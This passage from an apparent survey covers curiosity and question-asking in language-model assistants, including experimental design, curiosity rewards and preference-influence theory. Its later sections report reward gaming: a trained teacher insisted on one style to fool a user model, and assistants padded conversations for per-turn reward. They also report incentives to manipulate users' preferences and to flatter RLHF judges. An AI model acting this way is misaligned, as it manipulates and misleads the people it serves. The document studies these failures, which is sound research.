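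Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) later showed, in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, that AutoDiscovery could earn a reward for learning much the same thing twice. It used earlier results to propose new hypotheses but left them out when measuring the model's initial belief in each one. When the researchers put the 25 most similar earlier findings into the prompt before asking for the initial belief, the number of surprises fell by 37%. Experts judged that earlier findings already implied 30% of the supposedly surprising results in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

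Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search. The researchers also had to make the system skip hypotheses that earlier findings had largely settled and prefer those least like the ones it had already tested. Together, these changes produced 31% more findings that were still surprising given the earlier ones. AutoDiscovery had stored its results from the start, so the original flaw shows why the requirements to update and to retain apply to an agent's predictions, not just its records.

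### Language models and active inference

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare language models with the agents of active inference, the theory in the previous section. Both have a generative model that improves by reducing its prediction errors. Critics of the comparison say that living things learn by acting, while a language model only absorbs text. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a language model also acts, because people follow its advice, publish its text and run its code. However, the feedback from its actions to its perceptions is weak. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit contrasts this with moving a hand, which immediately changes what the person sees. The effects of a language model's output reach its weights only when developers train another version, if at all.

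They describe three ways in which the loop could close, from slowest to fastest: the model's published output ends up in the training data of its successors, developers train new versions on its conversations with users, or the model learns continuously while people use it. They predict that a tighter loop would make models more self-aware, since acting is a good way to find out which effects are one's own. For example, a person watching feeds from dozens of security cameras can find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

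Agents with tools can now act and read the result of each command within seconds. The result enters the context but doesn't change the weights, so what these agents still lack is mostly a way to retain what they learn beyond that context.

The comparison does not show that language models are curious. In active inference, curiosity comes from the information term in expected free energy, and ordinary language-model training includes no such term. Kulveit and colleagues expect a closed loop to produce a different drive, one to reduce prediction error by changing the world. A model that learned continuously from its conversations could predict a user better either by finding out more about them or by making them more predictable.

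## Choosing which question to ask a person

The simplest way for an agent to learn more about a person is to ask. It can choose a question using Bayesian experimental design, which statisticians developed for planning experiments. Here the question is the experiment, and the person's answer is the result. The agent estimates the expected information gain of each possible question, as defined in the first section, and asks the one with the highest estimate.

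The calculation requires a list of things the person might want and, for each one, the probability of every possible answer. Nobody can write these out by hand for an open-ended conversation, so recent methods get both from a language model.

### One round of questioning

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with 20 Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answers so far show that the target is a man born in the 20th century. The next round goes as follows.

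1. **List hypotheses.** The model names people who fit the answers, such as Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Hugh Laurie.
2. **Propose questions.** The model writes several candidate questions.
3. **Predict the answers.** For every pair of hypothesis and question, the model gives the probability of a "yes".
4. **Score the questions.** A formula turns these probabilities into an expected information gain for each question.
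5. **Ask.** The agent asks the question with the highest score and records the answer.
6. **Update.** The agent drops hypotheses that no longer fit and adds new ones. If only one is left, it guesses that one. Otherwise it starts another round.

With $N$ equally weighted hypotheses $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, the score of question $x$ is

$$EIG(x) \approx H\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_{n} p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\Big) - \tfrac1N\sum_{n} H\big(p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\big).$$

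This estimates the last form of expected information gain in the first section by averaging over the listed hypotheses. Choudhury and colleagues give these illustrative values for the two terms and their difference, in bits:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the target were known | Expected information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
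| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The last two answers are about equally hard to predict. But knowing that the target is Elvis Presley is enough to tell whether he is European, while it barely helps predict which kind of metal he would prefer.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use a simpler score without the second term. They assume that each hypothesis allows only one answer to each question, so the best yes-or-no question is the one that divides the hypotheses most evenly. With 20 candidates, a 10–10 split yields 1 bit, a 15–5 split 0.81 bits and a 19–1 split 0.29 bits. Questions with more possible answers can score higher. Asking which of the 20 candidates is right would yield 4.32 bits, but the user would have to read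 all 20, so they favour questions with a few possible answers. Their full score also subtracts a penalty for asking, but the penalty was the same for every question in their experiments, so it never affected the choice.

Assuming that each hypothesis allows only one answer works poorly for tastes. Choudhury and colleagues imagine an agent that wants to learn which films someone likes and asks for their favourite ice cream. The answer is hard to predict and reveals nothing about films, yet the question would score highly without the second term. Leaving the term out doesn't save computation, because both terms use the same predictions.

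### Getting usable beliefs from a language model

Language models are not very good at the first step, generating candidates that fit the answers so far. When Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted two earlier answers, it kept repeating a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Models also list candidates that earlier answers have ruled out. After being told that the target was a man, GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in its list.

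Both methods therefore prompt the model for a varied list of hypotheses, check each one against all the earlier answers, and give equal weight to those that fit. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' tests, equal weights worked much better than the model's own probabilities. Those probabilities reflect what is common in the training data, and a particular user may want something uncommon.

Developers also have to decide which of the model's probabilities to trust. They can use its estimate of how likely an answer is under a hypothesis, or of how likely a hypothesis is after an answer. The two would be consistent for a perfect reasoner, but they generally aren't for a language model. Choudhury and colleagues use the first, because uncertainty over a "yes" or "no" is simple to measure. A hypothesis such as a description of someone's tastes could be worded in countless ways, so the model's uncertainty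 over the wording is a poor measure of its uncertainty over the tastes.

They tested these choices with six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second copy of each model was given the target and answered the questions. The table gives the percentage of targets identified after 20 questions, averaged over the six models.

| How the agent chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
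| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt asking for a good question | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 44 | 41 | 34 |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 75 | 52 | 40 |
| Full expected information gain (BED-LLM) | 86 | 74 | 52 |
| BED-LLM, with the model judging which question is best | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| BED-LLM, with no check against earlier answers | 33 | 29 | 18 |

BED-LLM came first for every model in every category. The last row matters most for designing such systems. In that row, an agent with the right formula but unreliable beliefs did no better overall than one that asked whatever question seemed sensible.

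A second test was closer to what an assistant does. The agent asked each of 200 simulated users up to five multiple-choice questions about their film tastes, then recommended ten films, which the users rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from a simple prompt. Choosing questions only by how uncertain the answer was gave no improvement. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the simulated user ran on a different family of model from the agent. That is encouraging, because real people will not answer as the agent's model predicts either, but no real people took part in the test.

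Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried their method on 48 programming tasks. The agent could ask four questions about what a program should do. It could either propose a test case to confirm or give an input and ask for the correct output. More programs passed the hidden tests when the agent chose its questions by information gain, though the benefit was smaller for more capable models. Asking for the output was more informative than proposing a test case, but it would be more work for a person. A correct program supplied the answers, so the agent never had to deal with a mistaken reply.

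### When beliefs and behaviour come apart

The score in step 4 predicts what the agent will believe after each possible answer. It is misleading if the agent ends up believing something else or does not act on its beliefs.

BED-LLM has a mild form of this problem. Its formula assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule, but the agent instead discards any hypothesis under which an answer was too unlikely. Take the user from the first section, who wants either a short or a full answer and replies accurately 90% of the time. If they say "short", Bayes' rule puts the probability that they want a short answer at 90%. But that reply had only a 10% probability if they wanted a full answer, so a filter with a 20% threshold would discard that hypothesis. The agent would then be certain that the user wants a short answer, and in the one case out of ten where this is wrong, it couldn't correct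 the mistake. Choudhury and colleagues discuss the mismatch and argue that, in their tasks, filtering is still closer to Bayes' rule than the model's unaided updating.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examines whether newer models need this help. The researchers first checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. Someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, for example, would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate chats, models usually made errors of this kind in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. A system that collects its probabilities through many separate calls may therefore combine inconsistent ones.

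They then compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation in 20 Questions and in an invented laboratory with eight kinds of protein and six experiments, where the prompt stated how likely each result was. Models that answered without reasoning updated their probabilities badly in both. By the end, the probability they gave the correct answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the models' updates were almost exact in a simpler version of the laboratory, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in 20 Questions. In a harder version of the laboratory, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to run a simulation but made up the output. Once it could run code, it matched the Bayesian agent.

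Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need the strict procedures of BED-LLM. Their results are good evidence that current models can calculate with probabilities, but not that they can predict people. In the laboratory, the prompt supplied the probabilities, and in 20 Questions, the standard of comparison came from the model's own predictions, so a model with wrong but consistent ideas about users would have passed.

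*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that capable models give informative probabilities but do not always make the decisions implied by those probabilities and the decision rule in the prompt. Weaker models also changed their decisions when the same problem was reworded.

A small calculation shows why this matters for asking questions. In the first section, with the right kind of answer worth 1 and the wrong kind 0, asking raised the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.9. The question was therefore worth 0.4, provided that the assistant always follows the reply. Now suppose it reports the correct belief of 90% but follows the reply only 70% of the time. Its expected payoff is

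$$0.7\times 0.9 + 0.3\times 0.1 = 0.66,$$

and the question is really worth 0.16. If asking costs the user 0.2, the assistant's stated beliefs imply a gain of 0.2, but the user ends up 0.04 worse off than if it had not asked. The information gain is 0.531 bits in both cases, so it gives no warning. A developer can find the problem by simulating each possible reply and scoring what the assistant produces next, instead of asking the assistant what it believes.

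### Training the skill into the model

BED-LLM is slow because every question requires many calls to the model. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, did the calculation during training instead. They trained two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 20 Questions with 1,000 targets. They rewarded each question for its expected information gain, and added a reward of 5 for a correct guess and a penalty of 1 for every other turn.

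The second part was necessary because the untrained models rarely guessed. A reward for information alone would not have helped, because with 15 candidates left, guessing one yields about 0.35 bits, while a question that splits them almost evenly yields nearly 1 bit. The researchers therefore left out the information reward for the first half of training, until the models had learned to guess.

Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate on new categories. The larger model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat the researchers' own version of BED-LLM in two of four comparisons and ran 25 to 36 times faster. In one comparison, BED-LLM did worse than the untrained model. This never happened in the original study, so BED-LLM's results may depend on how it is implemented.

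It is less clear that the models learned a general skill. Hartmann and colleagues tested them in the role of a doctor who questions a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to copy the questions of a separate Bayesian agent, and the skill did not carry over in the same way to tasks left out of training.

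Requests to an assistant rarely come with a clear set of possible targets. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the user's request and groups their answers by meaning. A clarifying question is good if the answers fall into fewer groups after a simulated reply to it. Simulated replies can distort the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that if the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any vague question, the model earns its reward without learning to ask good questions.

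### When to stop asking

Kobalczyk and colleagues do not specify when an agent should stop asking questions. Information gain alone can't determine this, because another question nearly always provides some information. The example of the user with two possible preferences shows the difference between information and usefulness. The table assumes that the assistant can keep asking the same kind of question and that the errors are independent.

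| Answers so far | Expected payoff of replying now | Information from one more question | Value of one more question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.531 bits | 0.4 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.211 bits | 0 |
| Two that agree | 0.988 | 0.030 bits | 0 |
| Two that conflict | 0.5 | 0.531 bits | 0.4 |

The first question is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 0.4. After the user says "short", a second question still yields 0.211 bits but has no value by itself, because neither reply would give the assistant a reason to change its choice. If the second reply is also "short", the assistant will write the short answer it already planned. If it is "full", the two replies cancel out and a short answer is as good as a full one.

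An agent rewarded for information would ask the second question anyway. Suppose each question places a burden of 0.1 on the user and the agent's curiosity coefficient is 1 per bit. The second question then scores 0.211 − 0.1 = 0.111, so the agent asks it, and the user bears the 0.1 burden for no benefit. If the replies agree, a third question scores −0.07 and the agent stops.

The zero in the table is for a single further question. The assistant could instead plan to ask a second question, and a third only if the first two replies conflict. This raises the expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.972 and takes 1.18 further questions on average, so it is worthwhile if asking each one reduces the payoff by less than about 0.06. An agent that looks only one question ahead would miss this. *CA-BED* (2026) extends the experimental-design approach to planning over several turns, though it still chooses questions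 by the information they provide.

The agent in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks a question only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the user's effort. In tests on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines, scoring up to 1.36 utility points higher when the effort assigned to each question was high. The method needs no tuned threshold, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the user's effort.

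*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is a benchmark that tests the same ability. An agent has to make a plan while a person has some of the relevant facts. Because each problem has an exact solution, a program can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The agent therefore gets credit for finding the facts that matter, not for asking about everything. *CaRT* (2025) treats knowing when to stop asking as a skill that models have to learn separately from choosing questions, which fits Hartmann and colleagues' experience with models that would not guess.

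### Adaptive experiments on people

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users, but *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) reports two experiments with 200 real participants. Both used expected free energy (see the section on active inference) to choose trivia questions.

The first experiment measured how much each person knew. In the model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and this rises to 73% if their ability is one point higher and 95% if three points higher. Very easy and very hard questions therefore reveal little. The program's objective did not favour any particular answer, so it chose questions to maximise expected information gain, and it stopped when no question was expected to yield at least 0.04 nats.

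Participants answered 9.9 questions on average instead of all 15. To find out what the shorter test missed, the researchers replayed the procedure on data from people who had answered every question. It used 9.6 questions per person and kept 96% of the information. The same number of randomly chosen questions kept less. Early participants got more questions because the difficulty of each one was not yet known. Gautheron and colleagues caution against using such a test without calibration when the result matters to the person taking it, since later participants are likely to get more accurate scores than earlier ones.

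The stopping rule in effect allows a question only if it yields more than 0.04 nats. For the user with two possible preferences, it would allow the second question, which yields 0.146 nats, but not a third if the first two replies agreed. The rule makes sense in an experiment whose purpose is knowledge, but an assistant following it would ask the second question even though the reply cannot improve its answer.

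The second experiment had a practical goal: to find the trivia questions that best separate people with a college education from those without. Each participant answered five questions, and the program chose them by

$$EIG(d) + \gamma\,\big[\,p(\text{match}\mid d) - p(\text{no match}\mid d)\,\big],$$

where $d$ is a question. A "match" is a correct answer from someone with a college education or a wrong one from someone without. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a question that matches 70% of the time gets a bonus of 0.04 nats. Information dominated the early choices and usefulness the later ones. In replays, the method found the best question up to about three times as often as dividing the questions evenly among participants, but its success depended on $\gamma$.

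"Useful" here means useful to the researchers. The formula has no term for the participant's time or interests, although Gautheron and colleagues show that a designer can add a penalty for questions that take too long. An assistant's designer can also choose whether to add such a penalty. An assistant could follow the formula exactly by asking whatever is most useful to its developer.

### When the person is also inferring

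A trivia question has a right answer, and the participant has little reason to think about why the program chose it. People who talk to an assistant, however, often wonder what its goal is. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) proposes treating the person and the computer as two active inference agents. Each must infer the other's hidden states, such as the person's goals and the computer's settings, and each acts partly to reduce its uncertainty about the other.

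Mutual modelling between a person and an AI agent can have several levels, as a music app illustrates. A basic app reacts to a skipped song the same way every time. A better one infers what the listener likes. A listener who realises this may avoid playing a children's song for a nephew, so as not to spoil the recommendations. An app that takes the listener's reasoning into account can show them what it has inferred about them, so that they can correct it. The listener may then wonder why the app chose to show them that.

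This complicates step 3. A beginner who expects a patronising reply to an honest answer may say "intermediate". To predict that answer, the agent needs to model both what the person knows and what they think the agent will do with the information. None of the methods above does this explicitly.

Murray-Smith and colleagues offer a theory but no working system or results. They acknowledge that good models of people are hard to build, that planning takes a lot of computation, and that an interface that anticipates its user can be unsettling. They also say that the computer's preferences should align with the person's but need not be identical. For example, a tutor may have to set exercises that a student dislikes now but benefits from later.

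They argue that the computer does not need a complete model of the person, because two such agents will bring their interaction into a region where each can predict the other. This claimed advantage deserves more caution. The interaction could become predictable because the computer has learned what the person wants, or because the person has given up on requests that the computer handles badly. A measure of how well the computer predicts the person would look equally good in both cases.

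## Training an assistant to learn about its user

A language model can also learn to ask about its user during the training that makes it helpful. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write responses that score well. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that this method normally rewards one response at a time. A clarifying question leaves the task unfinished, so it tends to score lower than an immediate answer. Multi-turn training instead gives the whole conversation a single score at the end, but that score gives little indication of which questions helped.

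*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) adds an intrinsic reward at every turn for improving the assistant's predictions about the user. VIME, described in the section on reinforcement learning, similarly rewards an agent for what it learns about its environment. The added reward also gives the assistant an incentive to find out which users are different. Without it, if most users in the training data want the same thing, an assistant can score well by treating everyone like the majority.

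### A reward for predicting the user

Each user has a hidden type, such as a preferred way of learning, which affects both how they reply and which conversations they would rate highly. Wan and colleagues assume the type stays the same throughout a conversation. Their training uses four language models. The first is the assistant. The second plays the user and does not change during training. The third scores the finished conversation, and this score is the extrinsic reward. The fourth is the user model, which reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each type.

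Write $b_t(u)$ for the probability of type $u$ after $t$ turns, and $u^*$ for the true type, which the training program knows because it assigned that type to the simulated user. After each reply, the user model produces a new belief, and the program compares it with the old one or with the truth. The main rewards are these:

| Reward | Formula | Uses the true type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy gain | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
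| Log-accuracy gain | $\log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
| Accuracy at every turn | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - 1/n$, with $n$ types | Yes |
| Certainty gain | $H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})$ | No |

Wan and colleagues call a reward grounded if it checks the belief against the user's true type. Certainty gain is ungrounded because it measures only how much surer the user model has become. If the model's initial belief matches how common each type really is and is updated by Bayes' rule, log-accuracy gain and certainty gain have the same average, which is the expected information gain about the user. The averages differ when the user model is wrong.

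### Results with simulated users

In the first task, the assistant was a health adviser that questioned a user over several turns and then recommended an exercise strategy. It earned the extrinsic reward only if the recommendation matched the one the user's profile called for. Before reinforcement learning, the adviser succeeded 54% of the time. Ordinary multi-turn training raised this to 68.5%, and the best curiosity reward raised it to 87.5%.

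Wan and colleagues suspect that the assistant trained with the ordinary method memorised which strategies went with which superficial details in training, and that these links failed for new users. An assistant rewarded for telling users apart has to learn which questions do that, and this skill carries over better to new users. The explanation is plausible, but the task favours curiosity because it consists almost entirely of identifying the user.

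The second task had a different balance. The assistant taught a topic to a simulated student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities, and it had to teach well besides finding out which. Gemini, Google's language model, compared each conversation with one from the ordinary multi-turn method and judged which was better adapted to the student and which was the better conversation. These are the win rates in the July 2025 revision of the paper, where 50% would mean no difference:

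| Reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy gain | 57.28% | 28.16% |
| Log-accuracy gain | 75.95% | 54.43% |
| Accuracy at every turn | 92.09% | 12.66% |

Log-accuracy gain was the only reward that improved personalisation without making the conversation worse, and its lead on quality was small. Of the three rewards, the one with the best personalisation had by far the worst conversation quality, so a developer who measured only personalisation would have chosen it. An AI judge compared conversations with a simulated student, so the results are not evidence that a real student would have learned more.

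Rewarding accuracy at every turn made conversations longer because the total reward grows with the number of turns. Suppose there are two types of user, and the assistant's belief in the true one rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there for ten turns. A reward for accuracy gain gives 0.4 once and nothing afterwards. The per-turn reward gives 0.4 ten times, for a total of 4, and ten more turns of small talk would bring it to 8. This behavior is hard to describe as curiosity, since the assistant earns the extra reward by continuing to talk to someone it already understands.

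### What the shaping theorem guarantees

The three gain rewards are examples of potential-based shaping, which the section on reinforcement learning mentioned as a cure for the noisy-TV problem. The designer picks a function $\phi$, called the potential, that gives a number to every belief. The agent's extra reward at each turn is the change in that number:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t).$$

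Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one turn later, and $\phi$ is the belief in the true type for accuracy gain or the negative entropy for certainty gain. Wan and colleagues cite a 2013 theorem by Eck and colleagues that adding a reward of this form does not change which policy is best for agents with beliefs about something hidden.

The proof is short. Over a conversation of $T$ turns, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

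$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\phi(b_T) - \phi(b_0).$$

The starting belief is the same for every policy, so $\phi(b_0)$ cannot favour one over another. The other term vanishes if the conversation goes on indefinitely with $\gamma$ below 1, or if the designer sets the potential to zero once the conversation is over. With $\gamma = 1$ and the numbers above, an assistant that learns the user's type gains 0.4 along the way and loses 0.9 at the end, for a total of −0.5. An assistant that learns nothing gains 0 and loses 0.5, for the same total. The curiosity reward therefore gives the assistant early credit for a good question, which helps identify that question during training, and subtracts the credit later.

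The reward for accuracy at every turn, which made conversations too long, does not have this form, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also requires the final deduction. If the designer leaves it out, the assistant that learned the type keeps its extra 0.4 and the other gets no extra reward. The total extra reward then depends on the assistant's final belief, which can change which policy is best.

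### The teacher that insisted

Certainty gain has the required form, but it produced the more worrying failure. Teachers trained with certainty-based rewards did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. They kept insisting on hands-on activities even after a student said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as an attempt to make the user model classify every student as the same type.

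To see how the rewards differ, suppose the two types of student are equally common. The teacher can either ask which style the student prefers, which gets an accurate reply 90% of the time, or insist on hands-on activities until the conversation looks like one with a hands-on student. Either way, the user model ends up assigning 90% probability to one type, but after insisting, that type is always "hands-on", whichever type the student is. The table gives the average reward, with certainty and log-accuracy in bits.

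| The teacher | Certainty gain | Accuracy gain | Log-accuracy gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| asks about the preferred style | 0.531 | 0.32 | 0.531 |
| insists on hands-on activities | 0.531 | 0 | −0.737 |

Certainty gain gives both the same reward. Accuracy gain gives no net reward for insisting, because the 0.4 gained with hands-on students equals the 0.4 lost with the others. Log-accuracy gain gives a net penalty, because a confident mistake loses 2.322 bits while a confident success gains only 0.848 bits. This may partly explain why log-accuracy gain did better than accuracy gain in the teaching task, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

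The theorem did not prevent the insistence for three reasons. First, it holds for any potential, including one based on a user model that is easy to fool, so it does not ensure that the belief is true. Second, it preserves the best policy for the extrinsic reward, even if that reward is flawed. In the teaching task, the model that scored finished conversations did not take the student's type into account. As a result, even the ordinary method, which has no curiosity reward, settled on a style called "role-playing video", which scored well but matched neither type of student. Third, the theorem describes the best possible policy, which training rarely reaches. Training stops at a policy that scores fairly well, and the shaping reward strongly affects which one, because its purpose is to speed up learning.

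Grounding removed the problem in these experiments, but it depends on a label for the user's true type, which was available only because the user was simulated. For real users, the developer could use answers to a questionnaire given before the training conversations, or the users' later choices, as the label, but later choices also have a weakness.

### When the person can change

The simulated student had a fixed preference, so the teacher could only mislead the user model. A real student who has had nothing but hands-on lessons for a month may come to prefer them. Uncertainty about a person falls when the assistant learns what they want, and it also falls when they become more predictable. Write $\theta_0$ for the person's preference before the conversation, $\theta_1$ for their preference afterwards and $Y$ for their replies. The two quantities are

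$$\underbrace{H(\theta_0) - H(\theta_0\mid Y)}_{\text{learning what the person wanted}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{H(\theta_0) - H(\theta_1\mid Y)}_{\text{becoming certain about them now}}.$$

The two quantities are equal if the preference cannot change. If it can change, the second may be large even when the first is zero. This happened with the leading question in the first section, which made every user prefer short answers.

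Grounding does not help here if the label is collected after the conversation. Suppose insisting changes every student's preference, and the user model assigns 99% probability to the new one. The log-accuracy gain is then $\log_2(0.99/0.5) = 0.986$ bits, nearly twice the 0.531 bits for asking. Using a label from before the conversation would remove the incentive to insist, but it would also penalize the user model for correctly predicting that a student who tried hands-on work sincerely liked it.

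Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem in general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, the person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes everything that affects how they judge the assistant, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action can change both the world and this state. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same action may be good according to the person in one state and bad according to them in another. The assistant influences the person if their states develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

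In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this, so he rates the first exposure −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, its total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

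Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which a person has two possible states and a single action can move them permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could by leaving the person alone, influencing them becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead. For example, suppose an assistant earns 0.90 per conversation from a demanding user and could earn 0.95 if the user expected less. If lowering the user's expectations annoys them enough to reduce the assistant's reward by 0.5, the assistant recovers the loss after ten conversations at the higher rate.

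The argument appeared earlier in work on recommender systems, where the reward is usually a click. Carroll and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Evans, among others, for the point that such a system may gain by changing users so that they click more later. They also cite Krueger and colleagues, who argued in 2020 for keeping systems short-sighted so that influencing users never has time to increase the reward.

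Short-sightedness is only a partial remedy. It rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it also hides delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Multi-turn training lengthens the horizon so that an assistant can be rewarded for an early question that leads to a better answer later, but this means it can also be rewarded for early influence on the user.

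### Whose preferences should count

An alternative remedy is to change which version of the person does the judging. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Who judges the assistant's actions | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person as they are at each moment | Pays for making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
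| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping them develop further |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often leaves the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Misses delayed harm and limits what the assistant can do |
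| Privileged | One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

They compare standard RLHF to the final objective because people judge a response after reading it, so a model can earn more reward by flattering the judges or hiding information from them. The grounded rewards of Wan and colleagues are closest to the initial objective, since they use a user type fixed before the conversation. Fixing the type protects a student from a pushy teacher, but it would also discourage the teacher from introducing a style the student might come to like.

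An assistant that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still change that person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make Derek happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes Derek into becoming a poet. Derek comes to hate the life, but the assistant keeps pushing because the original Derek would have approved.

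The last objective in the table is their own proposal. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no assistant:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{no action}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

Among the policies that qualify, the assistant picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the user without becoming worse for another. This allows influence such as teaching or therapy that every version would endorse. But Bob the conspiracy theorist and the original Bob disagree about everything the assistant can do, so the only policy that satisfies both is to do nothing.

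Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their results concern optimal behavior in small invented examples, so they show which incentives exist but not how strongly a trained assistant would respond to them. The teaching experiment provides some evidence on that question. In it, ordinary reinforcement learning found the incentive to manipulate a user model without any instruction to do so, and a grounded reward largely removed that incentive.

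### Rewarding questions for the answer they lead to

A developer can reward an assistant's questions only when they lead to a better result, with no reward for knowledge of the user in itself. This training gives the assistant a reason to learn about the user in order to get better results, but not just for the sake of knowing.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to ask questions before doing everyday tasks such as recommending a book. A second model played a user with a detailed invented personality. For each task and user, GPT-4 saw the personality and wrote an ideal answer in advance. The small model held ten practice conversations of up to three turns for each pair. The researchers kept the conversation $s$ that made the ideal answer $g$ to task $t$ most probable, according to the original model:

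$$\text{score}(s) = \log p_{\text{original}}(g \mid t, s).$$

The researchers then trained the model on its own best questions and repeated the process. When the user wants a pasta recipe, learning that they are vegetarian raises the score because it makes the ideal recipe more probable, while learning their favourite film does not because it would not affect the recipe. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average increase in the score is the information that the conversation provides about the ideal answer.

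GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model after two rounds of training to those of the original model in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The highest rates were 65% and 62% when other models played the user, so some of the skill was specific to the model that played the user in training. Training also made the ideal answers somewhat more probable when the replies came from a randomly chosen different user, which suggests that part of the improvement did not depend on information about the individual.

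Training a model to ask questions could damage its ability to answer them. When the researchers trained the model only on its questions, its win rate fell with each round because it lost the ability to respond and just kept asking. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers also failed, because those answers drew on details that the user had never mentioned and the model learned to make such details up. Training it on its own answers as well as its questions solved the problem. Using what a user says is also a separate skill from asking. When the original model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate rose to 57% at most and then returned to 50%.

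Wu and colleagues reward the effect of each response on the rest of the conversation. To score a response, their CollabLLM method simulates how the conversation might continue and averages the result over several continuations:

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda\cdot\text{length},\,1) + \text{interactivity}.$$

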